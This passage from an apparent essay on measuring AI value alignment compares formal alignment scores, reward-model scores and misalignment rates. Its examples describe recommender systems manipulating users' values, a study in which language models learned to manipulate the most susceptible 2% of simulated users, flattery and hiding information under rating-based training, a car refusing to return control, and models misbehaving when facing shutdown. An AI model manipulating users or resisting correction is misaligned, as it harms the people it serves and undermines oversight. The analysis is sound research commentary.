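None of the formulas lets values change within a single calculation. Neither the preferences in Sierra and colleagues' formula nor the grades in Montes and Sierra's are indexed by time. If each round of the tax simulation lasted a year, the fairness grade in the tenth year would still use the definition of fairness set before the first year.

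Assuming that values stay fixed is harmless for ten rounds of a game, but a real tax code can last for decades and may change what people think is fair. The 2019 definitions allow a designer to treat the same taxpayer in 2026 and in 2036 as two agents, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

### The same behaviour, a higher score

The published uHelp score of 0.475 combines satisfaction of 0.5 for balanced give and take and 0.9 for an even division of work, with importances of 1 and 0.5. Suppose the members come to give both properties full importance:

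(1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.70

The score has risen by almost half, although members ask for and offer help as they did before. To get the same increase with the old importances, the community would have to raise its satisfaction of balanced give and take from 0.5 to 0.95, which could take a lot of volunteering. An operator who wants a better score may find it much easier to send members messages about how unfair it is when a few volunteers do all the work.

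The formula gives her a reason to make members care more about any value the community already satisfies to some degree. Dividing by the total of the weights, as suggested earlier for other reasons, changes this incentive but doesn't remove it. The score then starts at 0.63, and she can raise it to 0.90 by persuading members to care only about dividing work evenly, which the community already does well.

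She can also change the measured values without changing anyone's mind. Suppose every member assigns balanced give and take an importance of 1, but half assign an even division of work 1 and the other half assign it 0, for an average of 0.5. If the members who assigned it 0 leave and the community's behaviour stays the same, the average rises to 1 and the score again goes from 0.475 to 0.70. Sierra and colleagues list as an open question which subset of agents is best aligned with a given set of norms. The answer would help someone looking for a community to join, but a platform that acted on it could improve its score by driving out members who disagree.

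A system can improve its score by changing people's values only if somebody updates the importances and the system has some way of affecting them. This differs from choosing an aggregation function to suit the norms, where the designer changes the standard and leaves people as they are. The fixed values in the 2019 and 2022 formulas have an advantage here, because a system can't gain from changing people's values if its score never takes the new values into account.

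### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems that learn to maximise a reward. In their model, a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change that state, and the same action can be good according to one state and bad according to another.

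In one example, an AI system chooses each day whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob rates a day with such content at −100 and a day without it at 10. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates a day with it at 100 and a day without it at −100. If the system stops showing it, he goes back to his original views. The table gives the totals over ten days.

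| Values used as the standard | Show the content every day | Never show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial values | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's values on each day | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's final values | 1,000 | 100 |

Under the second standard, the first day gives a reward of −100 and each of the other nine gives 100. Over n days, the average is 100 − 200/n per day, which exceeds the 10 per day for leaving Bob alone when n is at least 3. The loss from converting him occurs only once, so it matters less the longer the system runs. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the long-run average reward is higher after the influence than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person.

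Planning only one step ahead doesn't prevent unwanted influence. A recommender that plans this way can still favor clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later makes people lose trust in the recommendations. Planning further ahead can discourage clickbait but encourage another kind of influence.

Bob's case seems to show that a designer should use people's initial values, but a change in medical ethics suggests the opposite. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey elsewhere in the 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. If a hospital had written down its doctors' values in 1961 and never updated them, its alignment score would have fallen as its doctors became more honest with patients.

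A designer who judges by the old values counts moral progress as misalignment, but judging by the new values rewards any manipulation that succeeds in changing values.

Some of the change among doctors may have been in their beliefs. Treatments improved, and doctors may have learned that most patients cope with the truth better than expected. A designer could try to hold values fixed and update only beliefs, but Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning rewards do not separate the two, and that doing so is very hard. This approach would also leave room for manipulation, which often works by changing beliefs, as it does with Bob.

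### Eight standards and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system might maximise when values can change:

| Standard | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The values a person has at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final values | It pays to convert Bob even if the system runs for only one day |
| Initial values | They can lock in a view that the person would have outgrown |
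| The values the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help people improve on them, and may still influence people badly |
| The values at each moment, as long as the system does not alter how they develop | Often the only acceptable course is to do nothing |
| Present values, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged set of values | Someone has to choose it |
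| Every set of values the person could come to have must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often the only acceptable course is to do nothing |

The 2019 and 2022 alignment scores correspond to the third row. If uHelp's members update their importances and the operator then uses the new ones to judge the past year, her score corresponds to the second row. Carroll and colleagues say that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings also resembles using final values, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

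Judging a system by people's initial values does not even prevent it from changing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial values will encourage him to become one. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing him to continue because his initial values are still the standard.

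The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, combined with a rule for choosing the best of the acceptable policies. It allows influence only if all of a person's possible selves would welcome it, which gives a veto to every self the system could produce. The conspiracy theorist Bob could become has a say in whether the system leaves Bob alone, even if Bob never becomes one. That self can't force the system to create him, since doing nothing is always acceptable, but selves like him can block help that all the other selves would want.

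### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that a better formula couldn't distinguish good influence from bad using the rewards and their changes alone. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired, but once she is energised she rates nudges at 100 and would want them even on days when she is tired.

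These are the same numbers as in Bob's case, and the two models have the same structure, so any formula that uses only this information must select the same action in both. Many people would accept the nudges but object to the conspiracy theories. Others would call the nudges paternalistic, which makes it even less likely that the numbers could determine which kind of influence is acceptable.

One objection is that the models are incomplete because they omit the fact that Bob's new beliefs are false and Diana's are not. A designer could record this difference and give deception a low grade. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on what the models leave out, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. The objection seems right to me about what a designer should record, but the problem remains for a score that records only what people value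 before and after, as the uHelp taxonomy does.

### Choosing for a later self

Philosophers discussed this difficulty before anyone applied it to AI. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about most. Her main example is having a first child. Paul argued that people without children can't rationally decide whether to have one by imagining parenthood and asking how much they would value it. They can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and their values may have changed by the time they find out.

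If she asked parents, many would tell her they are glad they had children, but parenthood helped form the values behind that judgment. Paul compares the choice to deciding whether to become a vampire when all one's friends already have and warmly recommend it. Their testimony is sincere, but it is unclear how much weight someone who is not yet a vampire should give it. Paul suggests choosing partly on whether one wants to discover who one would become.

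Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, and choosing by a weighted average of their utilities. If Bob's later self has a weight of w, showing him conspiracy theories for ten days is worth

−1,000 × (1 − w) + 1,000 × w = 2,000w − 1,000

Leaving Bob alone is worth 100 to both selves, since he keeps his original views. Converting him is therefore better if w is above 0.55. If each day counted equally, the conspiracy theorist would account for nine of the ten days, so the average would favour converting Bob.

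The designer could give less weight to later selves whose values differ greatly from the person's current values. This would protect Bob, but it would also have discounted the doctors of the 1970s, so the weights again have to depend on how the values changed.

An average also requires the two selves to use comparable units. Carroll and colleagues add that each has a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could rate the content at −2,000 to make sure that converting him never raises the average, and the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings. The model sets no limit on how far they could escalate.

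### Lock-in

Values are locked in when something keeps them from changing, even if people would otherwise have good reason to revise them. Writers on the long-term future use the term mainly for whole societies, but Carroll and colleagues apply it to individuals. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants when he starts using it. If he approves of unhealthy ways of thinking at that point, the chatbot may encourage them, although he would have come to question them on his own.

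*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence about larger groups. It suggests that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back to users, and then learn from what those users write. The researchers found this feedback loop in simulations, and they found lasting drops in the diversity of real conversations after new versions of GPT came out. The drops fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence that values became entrenched, because a new version may also attract different users or tasks.

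An alignment score could have a similar effect on a platform if an operator kept last year's taxonomy and rejected every norm that scored lower. If the community had since come to care about privacy, each rule protecting it would lower the score by limiting the data needed to check who asks for help too often.

Van de Poel recommends that designers make technology adaptable, flexible and robust, which makes lock-in less likely without requiring anyone to predict how values will change. For norms, adaptable means that a community can amend them easily, flexible means that people with different values can live under them in different ways, and robust means that they keep working well as values change. The combined tax norms are fairly robust, since they scored highest of the four codes for any weight on equality between 0.31 and 0.82. But a system that influences values could still move the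 weight people put on equality outside that range, or keep people from wanting to amend the norms.

### Measuring again every year

Many designers would answer that they can ask people again. If uHelp's members update their taxonomy every year, it never becomes badly out of date, and the operator doesn't need a theory of moral progress.

This works well when values change for reasons that have little to do with the system, and it can also work when the system influences them. The single mothers got the idea of an even division of work from another community through the app, but they could see where it came from, discuss it and turn it down. At the satisfaction levels in the worked example, adopting it would have raised their score from 0.40, counting only balanced give and take at an importance of 0.8, to about 0.52, but that increase is no reason to distrust their decision.

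But repeated surveys can't distinguish this case from a successful manipulation. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will say every year that he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a system on people's latest preferences.

Manipulation can also change a few people's values greatly while barely changing the average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved well with the others. If a platform manipulated 2% of its members in this way, raising the importance they gave some property from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.02.

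The operator can learn more by keeping the old versions of the taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno's formula already allows this, because the values don't have to belong to the entity whose behaviour is being scored. Suppose satisfaction falls from 0.5 to 0.4 for balanced give and take and from 0.9 to 0.85 for an even division of work, while the importance of an even division rises from 0.5 to 1.

| | Last year's behaviour | This year's behaviour |
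|---|---|---|
| Last year's importances | 0.475 | 0.41 |
| This year's importances | 0.70 | 0.63 |

If the operator published only each year's own score, members would see a rise from 0.475 to 0.63, although both rows show that the community is doing worse. Economists use the same method to compare prices over time, with both an old and a new basket of goods.

The rows can also show the score moving in opposite directions. If the importances of two values changed from 1 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 1, and their satisfaction from 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.3 and 1, the score would fall from 0.475 to 0.40 using last year's importances but rise from 0.50 to 0.53 using this year's. The operator would then need to know why people changed their minds.

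To find out what members would have valued without the app's influence, she could start by sending the messages about overworked volunteers to a random half of them. Suppose the importance of an even division of work then rises from 0.5 to 1 in that half and from 0.5 to 0.6 in the other. At the original satisfaction levels, the score would have risen from 0.475 to 0.52 anyway, so the messages account for the remaining 0.18 of the increase to 0.70. This estimate would be too low if members in the two halves talked to each other. She should also include members who left, or she might mistake their departure for a change of mind.

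An experiment can show that the messages changed people's values, but not whether they did so by giving good reasons. John Christman's work on autonomy offers a test for this. He argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist how it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided nothing kept her from reflecting clearly. The operator could tell members that the app had selected the most upsetting stories about volunteers, show them some ordinary ones, and ask again. If the importance members gave to an even division of work dropped back to 0.6, the operator should not use the higher figure.

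This test fails for someone in Bob's position, whose new beliefs would lead him to dismiss the explanation as part of the conspiracy. Asking people beforehand which kinds of influence they accept is safer. While rested, Diana could agree to a month of nudges that she can cancel at any time. Asking beforehand again gives authority to the old values, but it needn't block progress if people consent to a process rather than a result. The doctors of 1961 would probably have refused a rule that they tell every patient the truth, but many might have agreed to hear from patients who had wanted to know.

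## Does measuring alignment sidestep the alignment problem?

Sierra and colleagues informally describe the value alignment problem as the question of how well agents' decisions fit the agents' own values, but their formula scores norms, not decisions. They also say that agents may act on their own values, which may differ from the values behind the norms. A critic can therefore object that they have replaced the value alignment problem with an easier question and given it the same name.

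### The objection, premise by premise

Written out, the objection is:

1. A system is misaligned, in the AI safety sense, if it tends to act against what people intend or value. This can happen because its objective is wrong, because nobody knows the right values, or because it has learned a goal that departs from its training objective.
2. A degree of alignment takes as inputs a statement of the values and a model of how agents behave under the norms.
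3. The score depends only on these inputs, so it stays the same even if they are false.
4. Therefore a system can have a high degree of alignment and be misaligned.

Most AI safety researchers would accept the definition of misalignment, but it doesn't specify which people matter. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that a system can be well aligned for the company that runs it and badly aligned for the people it affects. The 2019 formula allows for this because its preferences always belong to a particular agent or group, so a high score may be accurate for one group and wrong for another.

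The premise about inputs is true, but researchers have needed fewer inputs over time. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), a norm supports a value if it "is meant to accomplish" a goal that promotes the value. By that definition, a curfew meant to make a town safer supports safety even if emptying the streets makes them more dangerous. Under the same method, adding a norm to a rulebook always raises its score. Sierra and colleagues criticised a similar program from 2018 for taking the support between norms and values as given, and calculated it from the norms' effects instead. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues went further by learning what each value means from comparisons. They cite both Montes and Sierra's paper and Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, so the two literatures have begun to overlap.

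Montes and Sierra's formula works with any model of behaviour, including one in which some agents evade taxes, so the premise would be false if it claimed that the agents must obey the norms.

The score also doesn't change when its inputs are false, but this is true of every calculation. The load an engineer calculates for a bridge stays the same if the builder uses weaker steel, so engineers check the steel rather than stop calculating loads.

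The conclusion is therefore correct but weak, since it means only that a high score and misalignment can occur together, not that they often do. Suppose a designer is 90% sure of each of five assumptions: that she has defined the values correctly, that they fit one scale, that her list of states is complete, that agents will behave as modelled, and that the values won't change. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If she is 60% sure of each, it is about 8%. These are the chances that her calculation applies as it stands, not that the norms are good, because the norms may still be good when an assumption fails.

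A well-aligned system can also have a low score. For example, under the reversed ratio in uHelp, a community of generous volunteers would be scored as unfair.

### When a simplification removes the question

Defenders of alignment scores can point out that every model simplifies. Galileo, for example, studied falling bodies as if there were no air. In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin called this method Galilean idealisation, in which a scientist simplifies a problem to make it manageable and later puts back what she left out. Sierra and colleagues similarly describe their work as a first step and list several simplifications for others to remove.

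Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the question. An engineer estimating how fast a puck slides down an icy slope can ignore friction and correct the estimate later. But if she is designing brakes, she has to include friction from the start, because it is what makes brakes work.

Assuming that a function captures a value is harmless for some questions but not for others. If a government asks which of four tax codes produces the lowest Gini index, the designer can take the index as given. If it asks whether a tax code is aligned with what citizens mean by equality, taking the index as given assumes most of the answer.

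| Assumption | How researchers can relax it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| All transitions are equally likely | Estimate their probabilities | Errors in the estimates |
| Agents act as the model says | Simulate agents with other goals and measure compliance after launch | Agents that behave differently when they think nobody is checking |
| The list of states is complete | Add variables when people report problems | Problems nobody has noticed |
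| Values stay the same | Update them and keep the old versions | Whether the change was an improvement |
| The grounding is correct | Use several candidates, or learn it from choices | Whether any candidate is correct, or whether the theory of how people choose is |

Estimating the probabilities is an ordinary case of Galilean idealisation, and Montes and Sierra already include them in their formula. The assumption about the grounding is different because each attempt to relax it brings back a version of it. A designer who assigns probabilities to several definitions of fairness still has to assume that the right one is among them, and a designer who learns the definition from people's choices has to assume something about when those choices express their values.

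The attempts still have some use, because a designer with three plausible definitions is less likely to be badly wrong than a designer with one. But better measurement will never remove an assumption that she can only move elsewhere.

### What the scores are for

An alignment score is easiest to defend as a conditional result. It measures how far a set of norms promotes fairness, given a definition of fairness and assumptions about how agents behave. People who reject the definition can still accept the conditional result. Similarly, central banks publish forecasts that assume a certain oil price, and readers who expect a different price still learn something from them.

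Norm researchers also have a different purpose from most AI safety researchers, which is to govern societies of agents that other people wrote rather than to train one powerful system. Traffic laws don't make drivers care about pedestrians, but they save many lives because they work reasonably well for careless drivers too. Agents with strange or selfish goals are normal on an open platform. Objecting that the host's norms don't give those agents better goals would be unfair, because the host never intended them to.

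This is a strong defence of Montes and Sierra, and of most of what Sierra and colleagues do. It doesn't cover Barez and Torr, who offer their version as a way to quantify the alignment of AI systems themselves. They say it captures informal descriptions used by the AI safety community, and they cite a paper on corrigibility, which is whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. But they also set aside how learning agents behave, and instead compare norms and values that somebody has specified in advance.

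A car in Barez and Torr's example could drive slowly and refuse to return control to its driver. It would stay in the state "safe" and keep its score of 0, even though corrigibility researchers worry about exactly this kind of refusal. Barez and Torr suggest applying existing methods to a survey of Europeans' values. The survey could improve the preferences in their formula, but it would not show what a trained car does.

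Another advantage of the formal work is that its assumptions are open to criticism, as the reversed ratio in uHelp shows, though only when researchers write them down.

### Reward scores and misalignment rates

AI safety researchers have numbers of their own. Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a prediction:

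P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that an answer is good. The scores have no neutral point, which an alignment score is supposed to have.

If people prefer answer A in 60% of comparisons, the model learns a score difference of about 0.41. It learns the same difference whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 60% of people always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. A system trained to maximise the score will favour A in both cases. In the divided group, it will go against the same 40% of people every time.

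Misalignment rates are a different kind of number. Developers report them in system cards, the documents that they publish alongside new models. Testers put a model in many situations, and a person or another model judges whether it misbehaved:

misalignment rate = (runs judged misaligned) / (all runs)

The covert-action rates for o3 and o4-mini are of this kind. One great advantage of such a rate over an alignment score is that it comes from the trained system's behaviour. A test may therefore reveal that a model has learned the wrong goal, which a calculation about norms can't do.

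But the rate depends on which situations the testers choose. The figures below are invented.

| | Rate in ordinary tasks | Rate when facing shutdown | Overall rate, 90% ordinary tasks | Overall rate, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| Model B | 3% | 5% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Model A looks slightly better in the first mix of tests and much worse in the second. The overall rate also counts a small lie and an act of sabotage equally. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, a model that never misbehaves will have a measured rate of 1%.

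*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues in which leading models with tools and some autonomy misbehaved far more often than ordinary evaluations would suggest. This is a good reason to test models in more varied settings. It is weaker evidence of how often they misbehave in use, because the researchers deliberately built scenarios that left the models few harmless ways to reach their goals.

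The three kinds of number share most of their assumptions:

| | Alignment score | Reward-model score | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines good behaviour | The designer, in a formula | Raters, by comparing answers | Developers, in a list of bad behaviours |
| One scale | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they report a single overall rate |
| Which situations count | Those in the model | Those similar to the training comparisons | Those in the tests |
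| What it assumes about behaviour | Agents behave as in the simulation | Nothing, for an answer the system has already given | The system behaves in use as it did in the tests |
| When the values can change | When the designer rewrites the formula | When developers retrain the reward model | When developers revise the list |

AI safety researchers are often less explicit about values than norm researchers are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences to stand for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. In 91% of the papers, the researchers didn't specify whose values they meant, and only 29 papers gave the number of raters. One exception was a 2022 paper in which OpenAI researchers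 acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 with a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

Smart and colleagues argue that this field has borrowed a theory of value from economics without examining it. They would rather start from anthropology, which studies what people value in particular communities. They measure what papers assume. They don't measure how aligned systems are or propose a score to replace existing ones.

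Smart and colleagues' percentages describe only part of AI safety. They started with four well-known papers, all closely connected with learning from human preferences, and sampled papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited them, so the sample was bound to contain many papers about preferences. They also acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into this kind of training, so the 87% is unsurprising.

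Some of the judgements were also difficult. Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static, so the finding that 53% of papers did means little. They agreed 89% of the time about measurability, and that result is more reliable.

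### Richer descriptions of values

If the problem is in the inputs, one response is to improve them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that both of the usual ways to represent values discard too much. A preference ranking records that someone chose career over family, but not whether she did so out of ambition or under pressure. A written instruction such as "be helpful" records a value, but it doesn't settle whether an AI system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

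Edelman and colleagues also worry that what a user values can get lost between institutions. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system counts engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The system, the company and the investors could each be aligned with their own target without the user getting that connection. They therefore want to align institutions and AI systems together, using "thick" models of value, which include people's reasons and distinguish values from cravings, fads and slogans.

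Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people at first wanted to answer with a biblical prohibition but said, on reflection, that they cared about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. These judgements form a graph, and an algorithm uses it to pick out the values that people consider wisest.

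The graph measures which considerations people endorse in a given situation, not how a system behaves. It could supply the upper part of Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, but an engineer would still have to write the properties below it. In uHelp, the graph might show that members think it wiser to ask who is exhausted than who owes whom a favour, but the app would still need a way to detect exhaustion.

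In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is an impressive share for such a divisive subject, but a process can seem fair and still select the wrong values. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system that learns values from conversations can wrongly record its own suggestions as the user's values. The same could happen when a language model conducts an interview. They also concede that work on thick models is "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

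### Targets that never settle

Spizzirri thinks better inputs won't be enough if they then stay fixed. The argument combines three older problems. Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose, some values have no common measure, and a capable system changes the world in ways that alter what its values mean. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent when that means giving clear explanations. Once the system can produce clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful, and the original training doesn't distinguish them.

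Each of these problems has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. A developer can keep several objectives to avoid ranking incommensurable values, but those objectives may change meaning as the system operates. She can collect new data about people's choices, but the data will still contain conflicts that it can't resolve.

Spizzirri attributes the trap to "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. Four things can become fixed in this way: the system's parameters, its objective, the oversight it receives and the concepts it uses to interpret values. Spizzirri calls a system closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed. Researchers could in principle test for this by checking whether the objective changes as the system operates and whether the system can revise its concepts without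 outside retraining.

These tests measure openness rather than alignment. The recommender that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist could pass both if it rewrote its objective and its definition of "reliable news" to match what converted users told it. Spizzirri therefore also requires resistance to manipulation, but admits that the paper offers no criteria for telling real responsiveness to moral reasons from a good imitation. Spizzirri also argues that the known remedies undermine one another, but accepts that this doesn't rule out an unknown one.

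By this standard, uHelp's annual revisions would count as repeated closure, because the taxonomy stays fixed between them. But Spizzirri thinks closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that do a specific task and have outside monitoring. A chess server clearly fits that description, and uHelp mostly does. The objection that fixed values are unsafe therefore applies much less to small regulated platforms than to a highly autonomous AI system.

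### Aligned for whom

LaCroix doubts that complex alignment can be measured at all. The account starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who may have different goals or know things that the principal does not. For AI systems, LaCroix describes three sources of misalignment:

- The system's objective differs from the principal's real goal.
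- The principal can't see or verify enough of what the system does.
- Different principals want different things.

Predictive policing involves all three. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but the program predicts arrests, which partly reflect where the police already patrol. More patrols in an area lead to more arrests there, which then justify more patrols. The residents can't inspect the program, and their interests may differ from those of the police department that bought it.

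Reducing one source of misalignment can increase another. If the department consulted more residents, it would learn about more interests but find it harder to write an objective that served them all. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what has to be given up to achieve it.

Counting poor information as a source of misalignment is questionable. If a system does exactly what everyone wants but nobody can verify that it does, people have a reason to distrust the system, but it isn't obviously misaligned.

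LaCroix argues that measuring the gap between a proxy and the true objective requires formalising the true objective. Anyone who could do that would use it to build a better proxy, so LaCroix concludes that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle". LaCroix also calls alignment a matter of degree, but doesn't propose a score for it. These claims are compatible, since a quantity can have degrees that nobody can measure, but if both are true, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that a system is aligned enough.

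The argument also leaves out measures that are too slow or expensive to serve as an objective. Governments already survey people about crimes they have suffered, including ones they never reported. A city could survey a few hundred residents in each of two neighbourhoods and compare their answers with the arrest figures. If arrests were three times as common in one neighbourhood but the survey found similar amounts of crime in both, the city would know that its proxy was badly wrong there. It could learn this without writing down everything that "reducing crime" means, even though it could not afford to survey every street each week to guide the patrols.
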